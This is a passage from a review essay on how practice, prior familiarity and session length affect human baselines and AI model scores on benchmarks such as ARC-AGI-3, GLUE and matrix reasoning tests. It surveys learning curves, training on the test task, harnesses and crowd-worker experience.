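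Practice may make scores more valid, even on questions where it raises them substantially. Powers (1985), in *Effects of test preparation on the validity of a graduate admissions test*, compared groups of GRE candidates who had received different kinds of preparation. In groups that spent more time preparing, analytical scores tended to be more closely related to university grades. Preparation also seemed to make the analytical scores less dependent on verbal and mathematical ability. A likely reason is that unprepared candidates had lost marks by misunderstanding the directions. However, the comparison involved only ten groups, and Powers presented the result cautiously.

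### Which score should a human baseline use?

Practice tends to make a score more valid when it removes confusion, but it can make the score a weaker measure of how people handle new problems when it teaches solution rules. The evidence that people learn narrowly is stronger than the evidence that practice improves validity. Studies of pilots, older adults and online volunteers all suggest that most gains are limited to the practised task and similar ones. The evidence that clearing up confusion improves validity comes mainly from the GRE study and from less certain findings about anxiety. None of these studies compared a short warm-up with long training in the rules on the same test, so the difference in their effects on validity is a reasonable inference, not an established result.

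The content of practice probably matters more than its length. The GRE candidates studied for hours, and their scores seem to have become better measures. But someone could read a list of six matrix rules in a few minutes and no longer have to discover them. Brief practice is usually safer because it leaves less time to learn solution rules, but even a short tutorial can teach people what the test is meant to make them work out.

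Psychologists who study validity usually want to know whether a test ranks people correctly, but a human baseline also depends on how high the scores are. If practice raises everyone's score equally, the ranking stays the same and the scores predict grades just as well as before. A study can therefore find that practice did not harm validity even though the higher average would change the result of a comparison with AI.

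Which score is better depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. To measure how people deal with an unfamiliar kind of problem, researchers need scores from people who understand the controls and the answer format but have not yet learned the typical rules. Practised scores are more informative about how well people can solve matrix puzzles once they are familiar with them, because first scores would underestimate that ability.

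## How fast do people improve within one session?

Within-session learning is improvement from earlier to later items in one sitting. Someone on the twentieth puzzle has already practised on nineteen others, even if nobody planned it as practice. How much this learning affects a human baseline depends on how fast people learn and how many items each person attempts.

### The shape of a learning curve

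A learning curve plots performance against the amount of practice. Most research on its shape uses response times, which usually drop sharply at first and then more and more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) argued that the curve follows a power law:

time on trial N = a + b × N^(−c)

Here a is the fastest time the person can approach, b is how far above it they start, and c sets how fast they learn. The main rival is an exponential curve:

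time on trial N = a + b × e^(−c(N − 1))

On an exponential curve, the gap between a person's current time and their best possible time shrinks by the same fraction on every trial. On a power curve, it shrinks by the same fraction each time total practice doubles, so going from trial 50 to trial 100 closes the same share of the remaining gap as going from trial 1 to trial 2. Someone on an exponential curve soon gets close to their limit, while someone on a power curve keeps making small gains for a long time.

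*Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading* gives an example of a power curve. In this study, 137 children worked through 20 grids of items (not matrix puzzles) as quickly as they could. On the group's curve, the time per grid fell by about 30% from the first grid to the second and by 63% by the twentieth. When the children then got a grid with new items, their median time was more than double that for the twentieth grid, so much of their speed had evidently come from knowing the particular items.

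### What averaging does to the curve

The power curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the children's median times. When the researchers fitted it to each child separately, it typically accounted for only 68%, even after they dropped the 12 children it fitted worst. Some of this difference arises because averaging cancels out random ups and downs, but averaging can also produce a curve that doesn't match the progress of any individual in the group.

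Suppose two people both start 100 seconds above their best time. One halves the gap on every trial, and the other needs ten trials to halve it. Both follow exponential curves. Their average gap shrinks by 28% after the first trial, when both are improving. By the tenth trial the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average gap shrinks by only about 7% per trial. The average improvement slows as it would on a power curve, although neither person's rate of learning has changed.

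Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) argued from individual data that the power law was largely a product of averaging across learners, and that an exponential curve described single learners better. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, accept this but point out that on both curves, improvement slows steadily from the start. In a clear majority of the tasks they analysed, the data fit a "delayed exponential" better, in which people improve slowly at first, before the rapid gains begin.

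Individual scores can also jump. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues report how two of them scored at the Atari game Frostbite. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of play, 3,510 after ten and 7,810 after fifteen. Joshua Tenenbaum improved more evenly, from 4,060 to 4,920 to 6,710. If many players each make one jump like Ullman's, but at different times, their average rises smoothly. An average curve that levels off after six items therefore doesn't show that six practice items are enough for each person.

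### Learning during a matrix test

The same few rules recur throughout Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known matrix puzzle test. Verguts and De Boeck (2002) argued that people reuse rules they found in earlier items to solve later ones. In *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) caution that most of the evidence for such learning comes from studies that used altered items or made learning easier than it is in a normal test, for example by giving feedback.

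Learning is hard to see in an ordinary Raven's test because the items run from easy to hard, so raw scores mix the effect of an item's position with the effect of its difficulty. A person who is getting better at finding the rules may still fail more often if the items get harder faster than the person improves, and even a steady success rate could hide a lot of learning.

Lozano and colleagues tried to separate them with a statistical model. They analysed the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 matrix puzzles, built from a known list of rules and ordered by expected difficulty. For each person and item, the model has this form:

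log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty of the item's rules and visual features + effects of earlier practice on them

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The practice term grows with the number of earlier items that used the same rule. A positive value for a rule means that the rule became easier with practice.

Only one rule became easier for the recruits in general, the one in which a feature such as size or number increases or decreases steadily from cell to cell. Each earlier item with this rule added 0.095 to the log-odds of solving an item, so five earlier items would raise the chance from 50% to about 62% if nothing else changed. Two other rules became harder, and one showed no clear change. The rule in which two figures combine to make a third became easier for just 19% of the recruits. Those who did better on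 a separate battery of ability tests tended to gain more from practice on that rule, though the link was modest.

An earlier study by Lozano and Revuelta found that every rule in Raven's advanced test became harder as people went on. That test was not built from a fixed list of rules, so its later items may have been harder in ways the model did not account for. The recruits' test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because combining rules in one item may add difficulty that the model does not include. Together, the two studies give little evidence that people learn a lot during a standard matrix test.

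### What a different item order reveals

Learning is easier to detect when later items are not harder than earlier ones. If each person gets the items in a different random order, every item appears early for some people and late for others, so differences in difficulty average out.

Fehringer used this approach in a study of Rubik's cube puzzles, where the puzzles within a level were equally hard and came in random order. In five of the six levels, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by at least 0.45 from the first puzzle to the last, enough to raise a student's chance of answering correctly from 75% to about 82%. However, Fehringer scored only the puzzles whose correct answer was "yes", so students would also have appeared to improve if they had just become more likely to answer "yes".

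In *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, von Gugelberg (2026) gave 300 people two practice items, then recorded their eye movements during a matrix test that mixed easy and hard items in a fixed order. People answered slightly faster as the test went on, and their accuracy did not fall. They also waited longer before first looking at the answer options, which suggests that they were trying to work out the missing figure for themselves. But they spent a smaller share of their time on the matrix overall, so they did not simply shift toward that method.

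People varied more in how their behaviour changed over the test than in how they responded to harder items. This fits earlier research on the item-position effect, in which people's results depend on where an item comes in the test, even after accounting for its difficulty and their general reasoning ability. Some people may learn the rules as they go, or they may gradually understand what the test requires. Von Gugelberg's measurements are compatible with both explanations.

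### Fatigue can hide learning

People also get tired or bored, which can cancel out what they have learned. Lozano and colleagues suggest fatigue or fading interest as a reason some rules became harder for the recruits.

*Daytime Sleep Enhances Consolidation of the Spatial but Not Motoric Representation* shows both learning and fatigue in the same people. Participants repeated a sequence of movements in several blocks, getting faster from one block to the next but slowing down within each block. After a two-hour break, they still improved from block to block but no longer slowed down within blocks. Looking only at the times within a block would have suggested that practice was making people worse.

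Flat scores across a long benchmark are weak evidence that people had nothing to learn, because fatigue may have offset their gains. A rest might reveal those gains. Rising scores may also understate how much people learned, for the same reason.

### New video games

People seem to learn more in a session when the rules are unknown at the start. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues asked 127 online workers to play one of four old video games for at least 15 minutes. None had played their game before, and they knew only that they could use the arrow keys and space bar. They beat random play within the first minute, and within a few minutes they passed the scores an AI system of the time reached after 115 hours of play.

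In three of the four games, workers also reached the level of a professional games tester who had practised for two hours. This comparison favours the workers, because the curves plot each worker's best score so far, which can never go down, whereas the tester's figure is an average over many rounds.

The researchers also tested what gave beginners a head start in Frostbite. Workers who started without help averaged 356 points in their first round. Those who had read the original manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched a good player on video for under 90 seconds averaged 1,144. Workers without help needed about five minutes of play to improve as much. Blurring the fish and birds beyond recognition made no clear difference. Beginners mainly lacked knowledge of the game's rules, many of which a page of text could supply.

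*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) found similar speeds on a much wider range of games. The researchers gave 90 simple games to 300 people, who typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred moves. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, the typical player finished all five levels in roughly a thousand moves.

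Such averages can hide people who hardly learn. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the typical participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. In one game, players had to find out what happens when different objects touch. A quarter of the participants tested the combinations systematically and learned fast, but 40% failed to solve two levels. More time would probably have helped some of them, but others may have needed a different approach.

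### How people work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC, consists of games instead of puzzles. Players see a coloured grid and act by pressing keys or clicking. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, which may add new rules or combine old ones. The official recordings of human players contain their moves but not their reasoning.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, published by Liu, Warrier and colleagues in October 2026, studied people who said what they were thinking as they played. It covers 144 completed playthroughs of 25 public games by 64 paid online participants. Participants first took a tutorial on the controls, then had ten minutes to finish a practice game. Those who finished it were offered three games, with up to an hour for each. Participants were asked to explain their thinking in detail rather than hurry.

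The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as "clicking a green support removes it". They recorded when a player first set off each mechanism and when the player first showed they understood it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the moments of understanding from the transcripts and moves. The researchers checked 100 of these labels and found 97 correct.

Players usually triggered a mechanism well before they showed any understanding of it. The delay averaged 91 moves, in playthroughs that averaged about 950. Players may have understood some mechanisms before they said so, and a few very long delays could have raised the average. In 57 of 1,425 cases (4%), players understood a mechanism before triggering it. For example, one player guessed that a green spot was the goal before reaching it.

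Once players had shown that they understood all the main mechanisms of a level, they still needed another 95 moves on average to finish it. This average covers only 228 of the 1,057 completed levels, because in the rest there was no evidence that the player had understood every mechanism before finishing.

In 37 of the 144 playthroughs, about a quarter, players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work. In half of the playthroughs, players described a mechanism only roughly. One said that an enemy followed the player's path and used this to plan a detour, without working out how many moves the enemy lagged behind.

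Players also experimented. About 9% of their moves served only to gather information, and another 28% both gathered information and made progress. About half of the information-gathering moves tested a specific idea. In another 41%, players explored something unfamiliar with no idea what would happen.

Liu and colleagues found only 15 cases in which a player settled on a false belief about a mechanism, 11 of which the player later corrected. Players more often admitted that they did not understand a rule, which happened 79 times. Failed plans were far more frequent, with 1,002 attempts that did not achieve what the player intended. Players recovered from 916 of these. In one game, a player put an orange object in place and then found that moving a yellow one shifted the orange one again, so they had to plan both moves together.

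Some of the trouble came from the controls, despite the tutorial and the practice game. The researchers counted 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, and players corrected nearly all of them. One player clicked repeatedly, trying to move objects along a track, before discovering that this game used the arrow keys. After a tutorial introduces the arrow keys, people may still have to find out what the keys do in a particular game.

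The study's main limitation is that it leaves out failed playthroughs. Anyone who did not finish the practice game could not go on, and anyone who gave up or ran out of time in a later game could not play the rest. This selection partly explains the high recovery rates, since a player who never recovered from a serious mistake could not have finished the game. The study shows in detail how successful players learn, but not how many people would succeed or how quickly a typical newcomer improves.

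### How session length changes the baseline

The number of items per person affects the human baseline even if nobody's ability differs. Consider a benchmark where people have a 50% chance of solving the first item. Their chance climbs towards 80% as they get used to the task, and the remaining gap halves every three items. These numbers are invented, and they assume that all items are equally hard and nobody gets tired. The chance of solving item n is then:

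80% − 30% × 2^(−(n − 1)/3)

People would solve the fourth item 65% of the time and the seventh 72.5% of the time. Their average score depends on where the session stops:

| Items per person | Chance of solving the last item | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 67% |
| 20 | 80% | 73% |
| 40 | 80% | 76% |

A model that scores 67% would beat these people by 7 points in a five-item study and lose to them by 6 points in a 20-item study. Most workers in the ARC study by LeGris and colleagues attempted five puzzles. If people learn ARC at a similar pace, that baseline mostly reflects how workers performed while they were still improving quickly.

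The invented rise of 30 points is much larger than the gains in the matrix and cube studies, and closer to what might happen with an unfamiliar game or a confusing interface. If the rise were only 6 points, from 74% to 80%, the averages over five and 20 items would differ by less than 3 points. With the 30-point rise, people who did five unscored items and then five scored ones would average about 74%, slightly more than they would over 20 scored items without a warm-up.

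## What experience do models and people bring to a format?

Researchers can count the warm-up items they give people, but people and models gain most of their relevant experience before the study. A language model may have trained on a hundred thousand multiple-choice questions, and a person who opens an unfamiliar video game already knows that keys open doors.

### Training on the test task

If a benchmark's exact questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this leakage or contamination and agree that it spoils a score. Outsiders can rarely check for it. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most models come with no published figures on how far their training data overlaps with test data, and nobody can measure it without access to the training data.

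Training on the test task means training a model on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks, without using its test items. For example, if a benchmark asks four-option questions about history, a model that has practised on 100,000 four-option questions about law and biology has trained on the test task. If the model had instead seen one of the benchmark's questions with its answer, that item would have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not consider such training cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it.

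Some developers mix question-and-answer material into the text a model first learns from. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one with the best benchmark results, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which is to rank web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the highest-ranked ones. Even those documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied test items would probably miss them.

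### How much of a model's lead is familiarity?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots, on two benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains multi-step maths problems. The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention training on test-like material around then.

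Some models had used far more computing power in training than others, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

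The researchers then fine-tuned every model, giving each a further, much shorter round of training. All the models trained on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before the MMLU test and about 600,000 maths problems before GSM8K. The older models improved a lot, often from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. The remaining gap between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant.

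Rankings changed too. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21.

Another experiment shows more directly that the format mattered. It used ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Like MMLU, both offer four answers per question, but testers normally check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no clear lead when tested this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. The lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options there.

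The questions tested the same knowledge in both forms, so the newer models' lead on MMLU probably came from being better at multiple choice. Memorised test answers are a less likely explanation, because they should have helped in either form.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 maths problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the usual way of setting out an answer. The older models' improvement shows that they could catch up when given the same training, but some of what they lacked may have been mathematical skill.

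### The same course for every test taker

The adjustment gives every model the same preparation before the test, so models that have already had similar preparation gain little and those that haven't gain a lot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, so the organisers let everyone train that way.

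A course makes up for differences in preparation only if it is long enough. A ten-minute lesson would not make up for someone else's year of preparation, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that models generally need substantial fine-tuning before the comparison is fair. Fine-tuning also changes what the scores measure. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) say that they compare models' "potential" rather than their performance before fine-tuning.

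The choice of training data also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on one benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore had each model practise instead on a single solved example, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. For these questions, the training rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

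Before this preparation, maths models fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. Afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared. A few models kept an advantage, notably one trained on the output of a stronger model, so familiarity does not explain every gain.

Wang and Heckel also tested models on hospital cases, where a model has to diagnose a patient from test results and notes. With preparation, MedGemma, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two small Qwen3 models rose from far below human doctors' score to about the same level. The doctors' score came from an earlier study, so only the models' preparation changed the comparison. The models practised on the test cases themselves, so some of the gain may have come from learning which diagnoses were common in those cases.

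### Generating puzzles by the million

A developer who wants a model to practise on puzzles can generate them automatically. *RLVE* (2025) describes the three parts of such a system, using sorting as an example:

- A template holds the wording, such as a request to put a list of numbers in ascending order.
- A generator fills in random numbers, with longer lists at higher difficulty settings.
- A checking program decides whether the model's answer is right.

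The model attempts each puzzle several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write or mark the individual puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 puzzle generators covering algebra, logic, geometry and common games. *TRON* (2026) offers another 520 for visual puzzles.

ARC puzzles are harder to generate in this way because each one needs its own rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the game version of ARC, describes a method in which developers ask a model to invent new puzzles and solve them. They check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, a secret test puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has already solved, so the model has less to discover. The NVARC team, which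 won the 2025 ARC competition with 24%, made heavy use of invented puzzles of this kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%.

People cannot practise on anything like this scale. A puzzle from the first version of ARC takes a person about 30 seconds on average, so a million of them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

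### What the Gemini 3 colour code shows

Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being prompted, which is the clearest sign that a leading model was familiar with ARC's format. If the model had assigned the ten colours at random, it would have got both green and magenta right only about once in 90 tries.

The model could have learned the colour code from ARC's public puzzles, which have been online since 2019, or from programs and articles about them, without having seen any secret puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure to ARC was accidental or deliberate. They believe it helps models solve ARC puzzles but cannot say by how much. The colour names alone would not help much, since most rules work the same way whatever the colours are called.

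Testers could measure part of the effect by replacing the numbers with unfamiliar symbols. A fall in the score would show how much the model depended on the usual layout, but not how much it had gained from practising on similar rules, because that knowledge would still apply to the altered puzzles.

### Preparation in the software around a model

People can also prepare a model without training it, by building a harness. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out the actions in its replies. It can also store notes, run programs or suggest a strategy.

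The ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 with access to only three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write small programs to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with this one, but on another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

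The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so the format had not stopped it. The foundation also concludes that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unseen games. These two results only partly support that conclusion. Neither game was among the three the builders had worked with, and the Duke harness helped greatly on one but not at all on the other.

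As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from people, so the model contributes nothing. For its official leaderboard, the foundation therefore decided to test models without special preparation, which it compares to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time.

Some software only helps a model remember what it has done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that history grew long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

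ARC Prize later adopted a standard harness that lets a model carry notes forward. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with another setup, a "Provider Adapter", according to EconoTimes (2026). In March, the leading models had all scored below 1%.

Letting a model save notes and keep its earlier reasoning gives it no information about a new game before it starts to play. A person likewise remembers what they tried a minute ago, and nobody would count that as practice. Giving the model a strategy written by someone who has studied similar games is closer to coaching.

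### What people know before their first move

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much beginners rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They changed how the game looked while keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 online workers for each version. Each worker could play just one version and knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

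| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
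| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. People lost even more time when decoys hid which blocks were objects, since they no longer knew where to explore. The 20-minute average for the hardest version may be too low, because many players gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay.

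Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to see by giving similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding what objects were, or which surfaces could support the player, made no clear difference to how long the program took. The program took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network inherently tends to treat similar images alike. The extra time people needed therefore came mostly from losing familiar cues.

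Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players assumed that a princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

People also bring habits from using computers. When Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys, so that pressing left moved the player right, the average time rose from 1.8 to about 3 minutes. The participants had presumably used arrow keys for years, and this experience normally helped them, although it was not counted as practice. The study did not compare people who use computers regularly with people who rarely do, so it does not show how much lacking this experience would lower a human baseline.

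To limit these advantages, ARC-AGI-3 leaves out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". This can't remove all of the advantages. Liu and colleagues' participants still compared what they saw to games they knew, such as Mario.

### Experienced crowd workers

Many human baselines come from paid participants in online studies, some of whom take part very often. Researchers pooled records from Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the best-known marketplace for such work, covering 16,408 tasks that 7,498 workers had completed for academic studies. The busiest 10% of workers had done 41% of the tasks. In a survey of 300 workers, many remembered taking part in common psychology experiments.

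This experience can raise scores. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. In a test of 100 workers, those who had completed more tasks in the past did somewhat better on this and other well-known trick questions, with a correlation of 0.23. On new questions with the same structure, the correlation was only 0.04. The experienced workers had probably seen the well-known questions before, and this did not make them noticeably better at spotting new tricks.

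A correlation of 0.23 is weak, and the researchers did not know which workers had seen the questions. But the pattern fits the retest studies, where people improve more when retested on identical items than on new ones.

Few researchers used to check for repeat participants, and only five of 132 published papers based on Mechanical Turk workers reported doing anything about them. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the marketplace's closing date, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), but people can also take part in many studies on other platforms. The same article cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of the workers were using AI to do their tasks. A human baseline that includes such workers partly measures AI performance.

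### Why practice has no common unit

Both models and people come to a benchmark with experience, but there is no good way to say which has had more. Researchers measure human practice in hours or items, and a model's training in examples, words or computing power. The video game experiments suggest that there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other.

In Dubey and colleagues' smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, and the learning program needed about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. With unfamiliar pictures in the same game, people needed about 6,500 key presses and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell to about 600. The ratio was higher with the original pictures because people could use what they already knew about ladders and fire, and their count left out the years they had spent learning it. A modern language model has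 also read about ladders and fire, so its ratio would be different again.

A single practice example can give a model far more practice than it gives a person. In the first stage of Wang and Heckel's method, a model practised on one solved problem. For the maths benchmarks, it attempted that problem 32 times in each of 100 rounds, or 3,200 times in all. A person given one practice item usually solves it only once.

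Researchers can learn something about past preparation from how much further practice helps, even without knowing how many examples a model has already seen. The older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study gained far more from the extra training than the newer ones, which suggested that the newer models had already had similar training.

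## What practice have human comparison groups been given?

Researchers cannot control participants' prior experience, but they choose how much practice to give before the first scored item. For language benchmarks, they often train people on dozens of solved examples. For puzzle benchmarks, they more often explain the controls and set one or two easy puzzles. Some studies go straight to the scored items.

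### Training on solved examples

GLUE is a set of nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured its human baseline with online workers. For each task, workers first answered 20 practice examples. The practice pages linked to instructions and had a button that revealed the answers. Workers needed 65% correct to move on to the scored items, but this requirement was a weak filter because the platform could not fully stop them from changing an answer after seeing the correct one.

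The workers scored 87.1 on average, against 83.9 for the best AI system at the time and 80.5 for BERT, an earlier language model. Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative and thought the workers would score higher with more training. On the grammar task, the workers scored 4.9 points below linguistics PhD students in an earlier study, although a longer warm-up would not give them a linguist's expertise.

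Both AI systems beat the workers at spotting questions with the same meaning, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs of questions, while the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on 1,000 pairs or fewer, it scored below the workers. Nangia and Bowman also struggled to write short instructions that matched the labels in the data. People had to learn from examples what counted as "the same question", because this was partly a convention of the dataset, and 20 examples were probably too few.

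*SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE, describes a training phase with brief instructions and a page of common questions for each task. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), workers on six of the tasks practised on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could continue.

Such a cut-off can raise the human baseline more than the practice does. If workers' accuracy followed a bell curve and training scores ranked them perfectly, keeping the top half would raise average accuracy by 0.8 SD. If training scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with later accuracy, the average would still rise by 0.4 SD, more than people usually gain from retaking a whole test.

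Both benchmarks also combined five workers' answers by majority vote. If each worker gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain from voting is smaller, but the reported score is still that of a five-person panel.

*CLUE* (2020), a set of Chinese language tasks, went further. For the tasks that had no human score yet, people labelled 30 to 50 examples and compared their labels with the correct ones. They then discussed their mistakes until they felt confident, which comes close to coaching.

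### One practice puzzle in H-ARC

LeGris and colleagues gave much less practice in their ARC study. In the tutorial, workers had to solve the same puzzle they had just seen in the animated instructions. It was fairly simple and came from the set of 400 that the worker would not be tested on. A quiz then checked their understanding, but they could retake it as often as they liked, so it did not screen out anyone willing to keep trying.

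Workers were scored on five puzzles drawn at random from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 harder evaluation puzzles, and had up to three attempts at each. They had to describe their solution in words before learning whether their first attempt was right, which may have prompted some to rethink it.

| Puzzle set | Solved after one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
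| Evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |

On their second attempt, workers solved roughly a quarter of the evaluation-set puzzles they had failed, and on their third, roughly a tenth of the rest. Feedback and another attempt can produce such gains even if workers learn nothing that helps with the next puzzle, so the success rates do not measure how much they learned.

A better test of learning would compare first attempts at the first puzzle with first attempts at the fifth. LeGris and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they released every submission and recorded action, so others should be able to make it.

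In the training group, 90 of 783 workers (11%) left before finishing, and in the evaluation group 242 of 946 (26%) did. This could complicate the result, because if struggling workers were the most likely to leave, those who remained for the fifth puzzle would do better even if nobody had learned anything. The first 241 workers were assigned ten puzzles each, as in *Fast and flexible*, an earlier study by Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021). LeGris and colleagues then cut the number to five to reduce dropout.

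LeGris and colleagues tested how much the missing results could matter by recalculating the averages twice, first as if the participants who dropped out had failed every remaining puzzle, then as if they had solved them all. The evaluation score after three attempts was 55.9% under the first assumption and 68.9% under the second. They considered both extremes unrealistic, but the 13-point difference is about as large as the gain from a second attempt.

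### Seventy-five ARC puzzles in a row

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) analysed results by puzzle order in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*. They gave 220 online workers up to 75 ARC training puzzles in random order, with a two-hour limit. Workers had three attempts at each puzzle and feedback after every attempt.

As the session went on, workers began drawing their answers sooner but did slightly worse. Ahn and colleagues scored each puzzle from 1 (solved at the first attempt) to 4 (never solved). The average score rose by 0.005 per puzzle, or a little under 0.4 over a full session. The workers who sped up most were not clearly the ones whose accuracy fell most, so rushing does not seem to explain the decline. Ahn and colleagues concluded that workers became more familiar with the task but no better at finding rules, and that fatigue may have contributed.

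The study by Ahn and colleagues is the most direct evidence on practice with ARC puzzles, but its design made a benefit hard to detect. They chose puzzles whose rules overlapped as little as possible, so knowing one rule rarely helped with another. They used only puzzles whose answer grid was the same size as the input, which ruled out grid-size mistakes that practice might have reduced. They also fitted a straight line to each person's results. If people improved over the first five puzzles and then slowly tired over the next 70, the line would show only a decline.

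In a smaller experiment with the same 75 puzzles, 40 people recruited through a university job board worked under supervision on a video call and solved 89.5% of the puzzles within three attempts, compared with 80.1% for the online workers. The study describes no practice puzzles for either group, but the groups differed in supervision, pay, breaks and screen layout, and any of these could have contributed to the nine-point gap.

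### Easy puzzles and returning participants

ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) gave most participants 17 puzzles. The first two were extremely simple, and people could try them as often as they needed. Puzzles this simple let people get used to the editor without revealing much about harder rules. Three of the other 15 were also very easy and served as attention checks, leaving 12 that counted.

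Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of 482 people. Most had given empty or meaningless explanations of their answers, but 12 had failed at least two of the three easy puzzles. Some of those 12 may have been confused by the editor rather than careless. If so, the rule removed people whom more practice would have helped.

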